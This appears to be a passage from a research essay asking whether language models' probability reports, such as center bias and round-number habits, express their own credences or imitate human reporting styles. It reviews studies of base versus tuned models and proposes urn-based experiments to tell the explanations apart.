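Even if pretraining is the main source of these biases, that doesn't show that the models copied them from people. T5 and OLMo were both trained on enormous amounts of human writing, but after tuning, one showed the human certainty effect and the other showed its reverse. An explanation based on copying would need to account for why only one of them showed the human pattern.

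A habit that first appears during tuning does not have to come from the tuning data. Developers often tune a model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama with ones built on Gemma. Early in their training, the Llama ones favored words about individual choice and the Gemma ones favored words about community. The gap narrowed as they were trained on more human preference data. A tuned model could therefore acquire a bias from its reward model's pretraining.

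### Tuning usually makes models less like people

If tuned models copied experimental participants more closely than base models do, they should predict participants' responses better. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. They measured the probability that a model gave to each participant's actual responses.

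Base models did better than their instruction-tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it has grown in newer models, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Tuned models vary less than people, but this doesn't explain the whole gap, because they also guessed the most common human response less often than the base models did. Binz and colleagues suggest that tuning for correct reasoning overwrites human shortcuts that the base model had captured. This would fit the results on the sixteen psychology questions described earlier, where larger models mostly no longer made the human mistakes about beliefs.

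The average has an exception that matters for the urn task. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, base models predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In games with a single round, tuned models were the better predictors about four times as often as base models, and on choices between two lotteries about twice as often. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves models toward what people approve of, and that this helps predict behavior only where people come close to the textbook answer.

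Reporting an announced 80 percent is a single decision with a textbook answer, so it is more like the lotteries than the bargaining. A tuned model might therefore predict the typical participant better simply because it is right more often. But Shapira and colleagues' measure wouldn't detect a center bias, because it is a correlation, which misses a uniform pull toward 50 as *R*² did in the Holt and Smith task.

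Most of these comparisons concern choices, and direct tests of probability reports are rarer. *OptimismBench* (2026) checked whether five tuned models' probability estimates obey two basic rules. The first is that two things together can't be more likely than one of them alone. People famously break this rule, but the models did so in only 0 to 10 percent of cases. The second is that estimates should follow the evidence as it becomes steadily stronger or weaker, and the models broke this less famous rule in 27 to 47 percent of cases. This pattern is not what one would expect from simple copying of human errors. It isn't clear that tuning is responsible, since all five models are tuned.

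### Round numbers that come and go

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked 15 pairs of small base and tuned models for a random whole number. Ansari calculated the probability each model gives to every number in the range instead of collecting answers, so the results contain no sampling noise. The table covers the range from 1 to 100. A value of 1 means a model picks those numbers as often as a fair lottery would, and each figure is the median across models, including a few unpaired ones.

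| Numbers | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10, except 100 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 100 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

In one study, base models treated round numbers like any others, and tuned models almost never picked them. Models seem to favor round numbers when they rate their confidence, since Dai and Wang found that multiples of five made up around nine in ten ratings on the usual scale. The two studies used different models, so nobody has shown this reversal within a single model, but both patterns are strong enough that it probably occurs.

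The reversal counts against the idea that models write round numbers because those tokens are common, since the same tokens would be common in both tasks. The model must have learned which kind of number suits which kind of question.

A model could learn that by copying people. People say they are 70 percent sure, and many would presumably avoid 70 if asked for a random number, because it doesn't look random. But the base models had read a great deal of human text and showed no such avoidance. Their prompt gave two worked examples instead of an instruction, though, so it may not have led them to imitate a person choosing a number. The psychological work Ansari cites doesn't discuss round numbers either. When Kubovy and Psotka asked passersby for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9, the most common answer was 7. They thought people chose it because it seemed spontaneous, and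 that people ruled out the endpoints, the midpoint, even numbers and multiples of three.

Ansari suggests that the tuning data might carry human habits of number choice, but did not test this, saying that none of the models' tuning data is public. However, the developers of one of the models, OLMo-2-7B, have published its tuning data.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, searched such data for a related model, Olmo-3-7B. The tuned version of the model answered 42 in 73 percent of runs when asked to choose a random number. In one of the examples used to tune it, a user asks for a random number and the assistant answers 42. When Vo and colleagues put the request into everyday situations, such as picking a number for a raffle ticket, only 13 percent of the answers were 42. By contrast, the model chose the monarch as its "random popular butterfly"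 in every run, and in 93 percent of the reworded versions.

They repeated this for 4,442 such requests and followed the model through its training. They called a favorite answer stable if it remained the favorite after the rewording, and wording-dependent otherwise.

| Stage of training | Requests with a stable favorite (%) | Requests with a wording-dependent favorite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8 | 8.0 |
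| After tuning on example answers | 10.8 | 25.0 |
| After all tuning | 12.6 | 38.9 |

Stable favorites were also much more likely to match the base model's favorite. A habit that depends on wording is therefore more likely to come from tuning than from the bulk of human text. Still, Vo and colleagues could trace only a small fraction of favorites to a particular example. They also report that stable favorites are harder to remove. Further training on varied answers cut stable favorites from 10.8 to 6.3 percent of requests and wording-dependent ones from 25.0 to 14.7 percent. The stable ones fell by fewer percentage points, but both kinds fell by about two fifths, so it is doubtful that stable favorites are harder to remove in proportional terms.

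If a model's preference for round numbers changes with context, that is evidence for learned convention over token frequency, but not for copying over credence. A model with its own credence of 0.7 would also have to learn that people usually state confidence in tens and that a random number shouldn't look tidy. A shift in a model's report from 70 to 50 when something irrelevant in the prompt changes would be evidence against a credence, but the choice between 70 and 71 is almost no evidence either way.

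How a model picks numbers is also a poor guide to the probabilities it can report. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time. It answered A in all 200 runs, but when asked to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30. If asked which urn the computer had picked, such a model might say "red" every time and still report 80 percent when asked for the probability.

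This failure grows with tuning. Jang and colleagues measured how far a model's answers were from the requested distribution, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). For OLMo-2, the distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after tuning on example answers, and 0.44 after the last stage of tuning. More training alone isn't the cause. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on a large amount of text without instructions scored 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.54.

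### Biases picked up from descriptions of people

The copying explanation needs a mechanism by which reading about people's behavior changes a model's behavior. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, ran four studies with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B to look for such a mechanism.

In their first study, the prompt said that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value, but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chose between 10 units of one currency for sure and a coin flip between 10 Tenits and 10 Tanas. Because the currencies had equal value, the choice should not have depended on which one the sure amount came in. Yet in 37.5 percent of runs, the model took the sure amount only when it came in the popular currency. When the sure amount was only 5 units, it still did so in 17 percent of runs.

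In the second study's prompt, people now preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the two equally would do the same, so the choice no longer gave a reason to think that people liked Tenits better. The models still favored Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's explanations always inferred that people liked them better. Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as copying behavior without understanding it. But the prompt was partly responsible for the mistake, because it introduced these choices with the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", and a human reader might well have drawn the same conclusion.

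The third study was about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. The models read about an invented experiment on coin flips that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7, then chose which flips they would accept. When the invented participants were loss averse, Qwen's choices implied that it weighed losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains. When the participants sought out risky flips, the figure was about 0.93. GPT-4o's figure varied less, between about 1.24 and 1.07. The number of participants, 43 or 10,583, made no difference, although a careful reader would trust the larger experiment more.

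In their fourth study, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models one of three real meta-analyses, which put human loss aversion at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. GPT-4o's own loss aversion was 1.79 after it read the abstract with the highest figure, 1.04 after the one with the lowest, and 1.09 without any paper. Full papers had a weaker effect (1.52 and 1.08), and for Qwen the difference between abstracts was small (1.17 and 1.05). The models took on the behavior even though the papers describe it as a bias.

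Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. Their last study doesn't quite establish this, because the models were instructed to answer using only the information in the text. A model that behaves like the people in the paper may just be following instructions. All four studies also put the descriptions in the prompt, whereas the self-fulfilling effect would have to come from training.

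The currency results bear on center bias in another way. The models copied people less when copying led to larger losses, and center bias leads to very small ones. If models copy people when the loss is small, we would expect them to do so when reporting probabilities under a scoring rule. The coin flips are a reason for caution, because as losses grew there, copying didn't decline in the same way.

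### From a stated confidence to its sources

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) comes closest to testing whether models copy the way people report probabilities. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth asked open models factual questions and then asked for the probability that each answer was correct. For each question, they searched the models' training text for ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the model's reply. A document in the first group might be about Alcatraz, while one in the second might merely contain the word "confidence".

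To estimate a document's influence, they calculated how the network would change if it trained on that document or on its own stated confidence. The more similar the two changes, the more the document should have contributed to the stated confidence. They then paired documents from the two groups and counted how often each group's document had more influence.

For OLMo2-13B, the documents about confidence won about 56 percent of the pairings. For the smaller OLMo2-7B and OLMo-7B, the documents about the subject won about 59 and 54 percent. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may imitate the language of certainty without basing it on knowledge of the subject. Tuning generally didn't change which group won, so they think pretraining probably determines it.

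The margins are slim, and averaging over the ten documents gives the opposite result for OLMo2-13B, with documents about the subject having more influence than those about confidence. The search also matches words rather than meaning, so it can miss relevant documents that use different vocabulary.

A more basic problem is that documents about confidence should influence a model's reports even if the model has credences of its own. Those documents teach the network how to answer a request for a probability, for example with 0.95. Whether it answers 0.95 or 0.6 to a particular question could still depend on its own uncertainty, as the stored evaluation in Gemma 3 27B suggests. Every attempt to trace a reporting habit to training has this problem, because a model can express its own credence in a style it learned from people.

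Xia and colleagues' prompt also offers no payment, and most of the other studies recorded choices or number picks instead of probabilities. Nobody seems to have tested a base model and its tuned version for the Pittsburgh effect of payment details, so we don't know whether either has it or which stage of training would cause it.

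## Designs that could separate imitation from credence

Experiments can show more than a search of the training text because the researcher can change what the model has reason to believe, who is supposed to be speaking, how the report is rewarded, or how the model has learned to phrase it. Each of the four designs below changes one of these. Researchers have run parts of three of them, mostly for other purposes, but apparently no part of the one that changes the reward.

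### Installing a credence by training

If a prompt states a prior, the model can report it correctly just by repeating it. A researcher can avoid this by using training to give the model a credence that no prompt mentions. The researcher invents an urn and trains the model on a thousand short documents, each recording one draw from it, with 800 of the draws red. The researcher then asks the model in a new conversation for the chance of drawing red. In other conversations, the model chooses between bets on the urn.

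Nobody has heard of this urn, so a model that copies what a typical respondent would say should answer about 50%. A model that has a credence of 80% and copies only people's manner of reporting should answer about 70% but bet as if the probability were 80%. A model that hedges should change its answer when the prompt adds a payment rule. Trained caution should produce noncommittal answers with or without the rule, and simple mistakes should make some answers too high and others too low.

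*Connecting the Dots*, a 2024 paper on what models infer from scattered training data, reports an experiment close to this design. Researchers trained 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and 8 of GPT-4 on snippets of Python code, each showing the result of one flip of a coin with a meaningless name such as KLS. Two of the four coins were fair, one favored heads and one favored tails. The favored side came up 70 percent of the time for half of the copies and 80 percent for the others. Each coin had 1,500 training examples, far more than the 122 flips needed to tell a 70 percent bias from an 80 percent one with 90 percent confidence.

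GPT-4 could then identify which coins were biased, and it usually chose correctly when asked whether to bet 25 or 75 on heads. It had more trouble with exact numbers. When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, all the copies favored 0.8, though those trained on 0.8 favored it more strongly.

The training hadn't taught the models the intended probabilities. On the training task, they assigned a probability of about 0.97 to a side that came up 80 percent of the time, and about 0.82 to one that came up 70 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that earlier tuning had made the models put too much probability on one answer, or that OpenAI's training service did something they couldn't see.

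Center bias is easy to mismeasure. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.97 and reports 0.80, which matches the training frequency exactly. Explaining that report as a weighted average of 0.97 and 0.5 requires giving 0.5 more than a third of the weight, a stronger pull than the Pittsburgh students showed. A researcher therefore has to compare reports with what the model learned. Rescoring the written-out biases this way improved GPT-4's scores and worsened GPT-3.5's, so the comparison was inconclusive.

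*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that might avoid the trap. It trains a model on the correct probability of every possible next token instead of on one random result at a time. The team trained 12 models to produce random numbers from 24 kinds of distribution, and the typical error on 12 other kinds fell by a factor of two to four. Their prompts always described the distribution, though, so the models learned to follow a description rather than to remember a frequency.

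Set frequencies work even less well for questions that have a right answer. A model that has seen each math problem once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one should rate the two equally if it simply matches frequencies. But models that learn from contradictory data tend to prefer the correct answer, according to *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026). Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of four small models on 52 well-known facts and varied the share of false statements. With half of the statements false, the models preferred the false answer on 27 to 33 percent of the questions, and with at least 90 percent false, on more than 55 percent. The preferences stayed put for long stretches and then jumped, instead of passing through intermediate stages of doubt. (Churina and colleagues counted a preference as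 false once the false answer became the likelier one, which makes a gradual change look more sudden.)

Attributing a claim to a source that is right 80 percent of the time probably wouldn't give a model a credence of 0.8 in that claim either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that the apparent credibility of training documents mattered much less than whether they agreed with each other and clearly restated the claim. Invented coins and urns are therefore the best material.

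The weak point of this design is checking that the training worked, because the researcher knows the training frequency for certain but has to infer the credence. Anthropic tests an implanted fact in three ways: whether the model applies it in related reasoning, whether the model maintains it when challenged, and whether the network represents it like genuine knowledge. A model's answers alone can mislead. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers trained copies of a Qwen model to assert false facts. All of the copies did so, but a probe showed that some still represented the true version as true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that checking for an installed belief takes essentially the same methods as checking for any other.

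### Changing the evidence and the speaker separately

A prompt can also vary whose answer it asks for. Suppose it says that the red urn had an 80 percent chance of being chosen, and that two thirds of the balls in the red urn and one third of the balls in the blue urn are red. It then reports no draw, one red ball, or three red balls drawn with replacement. These multiply the odds on the red urn by 1, 2 and 8. The prompt asks for the model's own answer, the answer a student in a laboratory would give, or the answer an ideal reasoner would give. The reported probability should change with the draws if it expresses a credence, and with whose answer is requested if it copies a style of answering.

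The evidence also distinguishes between two models that both start by reporting 70, one because it doubts the announcement and the other because it shades its report toward 50. The table assumes that the shaded report is a weighted average, with two thirds of the weight on the credence and one third on 50.

| Reporter | No draw (%) | One red ball (%) | Three red balls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of 0.8, reported exactly | 80 | 89 | 97 |
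| Credence of 0.8, shaded toward 50 | 70 | 76 | 81 |
| Credence of 0.7, reported exactly | 70 | 82 | 95 |

The shaded report never passes 83, however many red balls come up. If a model gives the second row when it answers as a student and the first when it answers as an ideal reasoner, the shading is part of the student role. The most interesting result is then which row the model gives when it answers as itself.

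The closest existing experiment concerns spirits rather than urns. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) told six models about a fictional village where one person had forecast the river correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10 of 20. The models rated from 0 to 100 how likely a claim was when one or the other endorsed it, answering either as themselves or as a lifelong resident of a village where people believe spirits exist.

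For new river forecasts, an endorsement by the better forecaster raised the rating by 15.5 to 41.1 points more than one by the worse forecaster. An ideal reasoner who knew only the two records and estimated each forecaster's accuracy with Laplace's rule would put the difference at about 36 points. Llama 3.3 and GPT-5 showed only about half that difference, which looks like center bias. But GPT-5 recalled the better forecaster's score as 14.25 on average, which would justify a difference of only about 19 points. GPT-5's difference was 19.3 points, so faulty memory could explain the whole shortfall. Researchers who run the urn version should therefore ask the model to repeat the evidence.

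When the models answered as a villager, their ratings of spiritual claims that nobody had endorsed rose from between 0 and 7 to between 26 and 63. Five models had given the forecaster's record much less weight for spiritual claims than for natural ones when answering as themselves, and four of them still did so as a villager. So changing the speaker affected the level of the ratings more than how the models used the evidence. This experiment can't isolate reporting style, though, because a villager has different beliefs about spirits. The urn version avoids this problem because the student, the model and the ideal reasoner all see the same 80 percent.

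Guan also gave models the profiles of real survey participants and asked them to answer as those people. The models' starting confidence in religious beliefs was 5.08 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale, close to the human average of 5.39. But when a trusted expert called the mechanism behind the belief a mystery, people's confidence fell by 0.61 points, while the models' changed by between −0.25 and +0.09. A model can match a group's confidence without matching how that confidence changes, so a test that asks a model to answer as a student should include the balls drawn as well as the announced prior.

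Expert roles seem to affect mainly style. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), a study of 38 expert roles and 1,140 questions, found that assigning a role made answers sound more expert and less readable, with only small differences in overall quality.

The design also needs a draw that carries no information, for example from urns with identical contents, because a report that rises after a red ball is evidence of a credence only if it does not change when the ball is uninformative. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers told a Gemma and a Qwen model which of four options a predictor had picked and how often the predictor was right. Both models moved substantially toward its pick even when its stated accuracy was 25 percent, which is chance level, and even when it was 0.

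A more basic weakness is that the ideal reasoner is also a role, and on the role-play view the model itself is one too. The design can show that center bias comes with a particular role, but it can't show that the model has a credence independent of all its roles.

### Paying for a report that moves away from 50

Risk aversion and copied center bias normally push a reported probability in the same direction, but a payment outside the scoring rule can make them push in opposite directions.

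Take someone with a credence of 0.3, the quadratic rule with a top payment of one dollar, and the square root as the value of money. Let *A* and *B* again be what the rule pays if the event happens and if it doesn't. For the best report *r*, the equation derived earlier gives

*r*/(1 − *r*) = (3/7) × √(*B*/*A*),

and the solution is a report of about 0.35. Now suppose they also receive an extra dollar if the event happens. Their total in that case is *A* + 1, so the equation becomes

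*r*/(1 − *r*) = (3/7) × √[*B*/(*A* + 1)],

and the best report falls to about 0.26. The extra dollar already makes them better off if the event happens, so they lower the report to earn more if it doesn't. Someone who copies center bias would still report more than 0.3, because a pull toward 0.5 can't take a report of 0.3 downward.

The table also includes the opposite case, where the extra dollar comes if the event doesn't happen, and the binarized rule with a one-dollar prize. The last column uses the weight of 0.22 on 50 percent that Danz and colleagues estimated with full payment details.

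| Extra dollar | Risk-neutral, either rule | Square root, quadratic rule | Square root, binarized rule | Copied center bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| If the event happens | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| If it doesn't happen | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The binarized rule makes risk attitude irrelevant only when the respondent has nothing else at stake. Winning another dollar is worth √2 − 1, or about 0.41, to someone who already has the extra dollar, and 1 to someone who doesn't. The best report therefore has odds of 3/7 × 0.41, which is a probability of 0.15. This version is the better test because reports of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.51 would still differ after rounding to the nearest ten percentage points, whereas 0.26 and 0.30 would both round to 0.30.

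A model that moved its report in this way would also differ from most people, since hardly anyone in the auction experiment by Crosetto and colleagues used their report as insurance. A model that copied typical participants should therefore ignore the extra dollar. A model with a credence of 0.3 and no dislike of risk should ignore it too, and report 0.30.

No one appears to have published a test of this design on a language model. Researchers could adapt existing scored games. In *REHEARSE* (2025), for example, models play 50 rounds in which they answer a question, state their confidence and gain or lose points. They would have to change the feedback, because comments such as "You are currently overconfident" directly prompt a model to lower its stated confidence.

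This design can't separate a model's own risk attitude from a role-played one. A report of 0.15 could come from a model that dislikes risk or from one that plays a careful investor, a role common in economics textbooks. The test is also useless for a model that is indifferent to risk, as GPT-5.6 was with small gambles, so the researcher should first measure how the model gambles at the same stakes. A model may also ignore the dollar because the money exists only in the prompt.

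### Training the human style away

If center bias and round numbers are only imitated habits of reporting, a researcher should be able to remove them without changing anything else about the model. The researcher could train a model to answer urn questions with exact numbers, then test it on different questions, such as medical cases. If the biases were only imitation, its reports on medical cases should also become more exact, while its diagnoses and bets stay the same. If the old reports expressed real uncertainty, the urn training shouldn't make its probabilities about patients more extreme unless its decisions change too.

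Several studies, including the work by Baldelli and colleagues, show that training can change how a model uses numbers. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained models to sample from the distributions they state, using opinion-survey questions and 800 descriptions of urn draws. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120b on questions about past news events and rewarded it with one of five scoring rules, which gives the model real stakes that a promise in a prompt lacks. All five rules reward honest reports in theory, but they produced models that forecast differently. The quadratic rule gave the lowest squared error, and a logarithmic rule gave the smallest gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The choice of rule therefore affects reports even when the incentive is correct, and this kind of training may replace a model's human-like style of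 reporting with another style.

None of these studies removed the human reporting style and then checked whether the model's choices had changed. The training experiment by Sun and colleagues comes closest, since rewarding accurate reports improved the small model's reports far more than its decisions.

The main difficulty is that training on style can change more than style. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. On factual questions that both models could answer correctly, a model trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as one trained on the opposite outlook, though the training data contained no such questions. Training a model to sound precise might likewise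 make its decisions bolder, and a researcher could mistake that change for proof that the old reports had expressed a credence.

Wu and colleagues used two controls that would help here. They trained some copies on emotionally neutral replies, to see what training does by itself. They also presented the same sentences as another person's thoughts or as worksheet examples, which weakened the effect but left at least half of it. For the urns, one copy could learn exact reports as its own answers, a second could learn the same reports as a statistician's answers, and a third could train on unrelated text. The researcher should also test general ability, because Baldelli and colleagues' training sometimes made models worse at arithmetic.

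Researchers can alter a network's activity while it runs, without retraining it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified components that produce the stated confidence. They respond to whether the model has committed to an answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer is right. When a model had called Henry Feilden an architect, replacing that answer with the correct "politician" lowered its confidence about as much as replacing it with the wrong "priest". One could suppress such components and see whether the model's choices change.

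Intervening on confidence itself does change choices. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. In Gemma 3 27B, raising an internal confidence signal made the model abstain less often, and lowering it made the model abstain more. In all four models, stated confidence also helped predict abstention beyond what the token probabilities predicted. That is hard to explain if the models only imitate how people state confidence, unless they also imitate when people decline to answer. However, part of the internal signal may be a tendency to answer, because the researchers built it by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions where it preferred it only slightly.

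### One experiment with an induced prior

The four designs fit into a single experiment with the Pittsburgh urns. It would combine announced chances of 20, 30, 50, 70 and 80 percent with the three speakers, the three amounts of evidence and four payment conditions: no payment, the binarized rule with its winning chances, that rule with an extra dollar if the urn is red, and that rule with an extra dollar if the urn is blue. Running each of the 180 combinations 50 times in each of a dozen wordings would produce 108,000 short answers per model. The models would be the base model, its tuned version and a copy trained to report exactly. In separate conversations, each model would also make the series of decisions at known thresholds, to show where its choices switch.

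Researchers need to take care in how they present the prior to the model. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models the same information about a coin as a list of flips, as counts, as a rate that a source reports, or as an instruction to assume a rate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of heads as the next token rose by 0.74 points for each point in the rate shown by a list of 64 flips, but by only 0.01 for each point in a rate that a source reported. The smaller models' written estimates instead followed statements closely and lists hardly at all. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, also found that flips in the prompt outweigh an explicit statement of the coin's bias. A researcher who tells a model that red has an 80 percent chance and then looks up the token probability of "red" could wrongly conclude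 that the model doesn't believe the statement.

Li and colleagues also measured how firmly a model holds an estimate. They added 16 new flips and compared the influence of the old evidence with that of the new. Sixty-four old flips should count as much as 64 new ones. They counted as much as 20 to 53 new flips when the model saw a list and 9 to 151 when it saw the totals, but 58 to 67 in either format if the model first wrote out the counts. Because the measure is a ratio, a uniform pull toward 50 shrinks both influences equally and cancels out. If the experiment included a version that showed past draws instead of announcing the chance, copied center bias would leave this measure unchanged, while doubt about the old draws would lower it.

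A model may not hold a prior firmly just because the prompt states it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that models give up facts stated in the prompt more easily under push-back than facts they learned from training documents. The experiment should therefore include an urn whose frequency the model learned in training.

The table lists results that would count against each explanation, for a model that shades its reports toward 50 in its own voice.

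| Explanation | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Own uncertainty | The model reports 70 for a prior of 80, but its decisions switch at 0.8 and its report stalls near 81 after three red balls |
| Copied reporting | The extra dollar takes its report on a prior of 30 well below 30, or the shading is the same for all three speakers |
| Hedging | It shades as much without any payment, or the extra dollar changes nothing |
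| Trained caution | The base model shades as much as the tuned one, or the shading appears only with payment details |
| Error | It still shades toward 50 after repeating the prior and working out the winning chances correctly |

Equal shading for all speakers is weak evidence against copying, because the model may have learned one human habit and applied it to every speaker. A report far below 30 is strong evidence against copied center bias, but the model could still be copying a person who hedges. A base model that doesn't shade may have misunderstood the task, and its score on the neutral questions helps show whether it did.

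Mixed results are likely, and some would be easy to interpret. If the model reports 70 as itself and as a student but 80 as an ideal reasoner, and its decisions switch at 0.8 throughout, it has a usable credence of 0.8 and reports it in a human style. Training the style away should then raise its own report to 80 without changing its decisions. If the decisions also switch at 0.7, the most informative result is where they switch after the three red balls. A switch at 0.95 fits a real credence of 0.7 before them, while a switch near 0.8 suggests that the model copies human caution in its choices as well as in its words.

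The researcher should start with the announced priors, in the model's own voice, with and without payment details, because this part takes the least work. It needs 120 prompts in total across the dozen wordings, and no training. If a model reports every prior exactly in both conditions, it has no center bias on this task, and the researcher can skip the extra dollar and the style training for that model.
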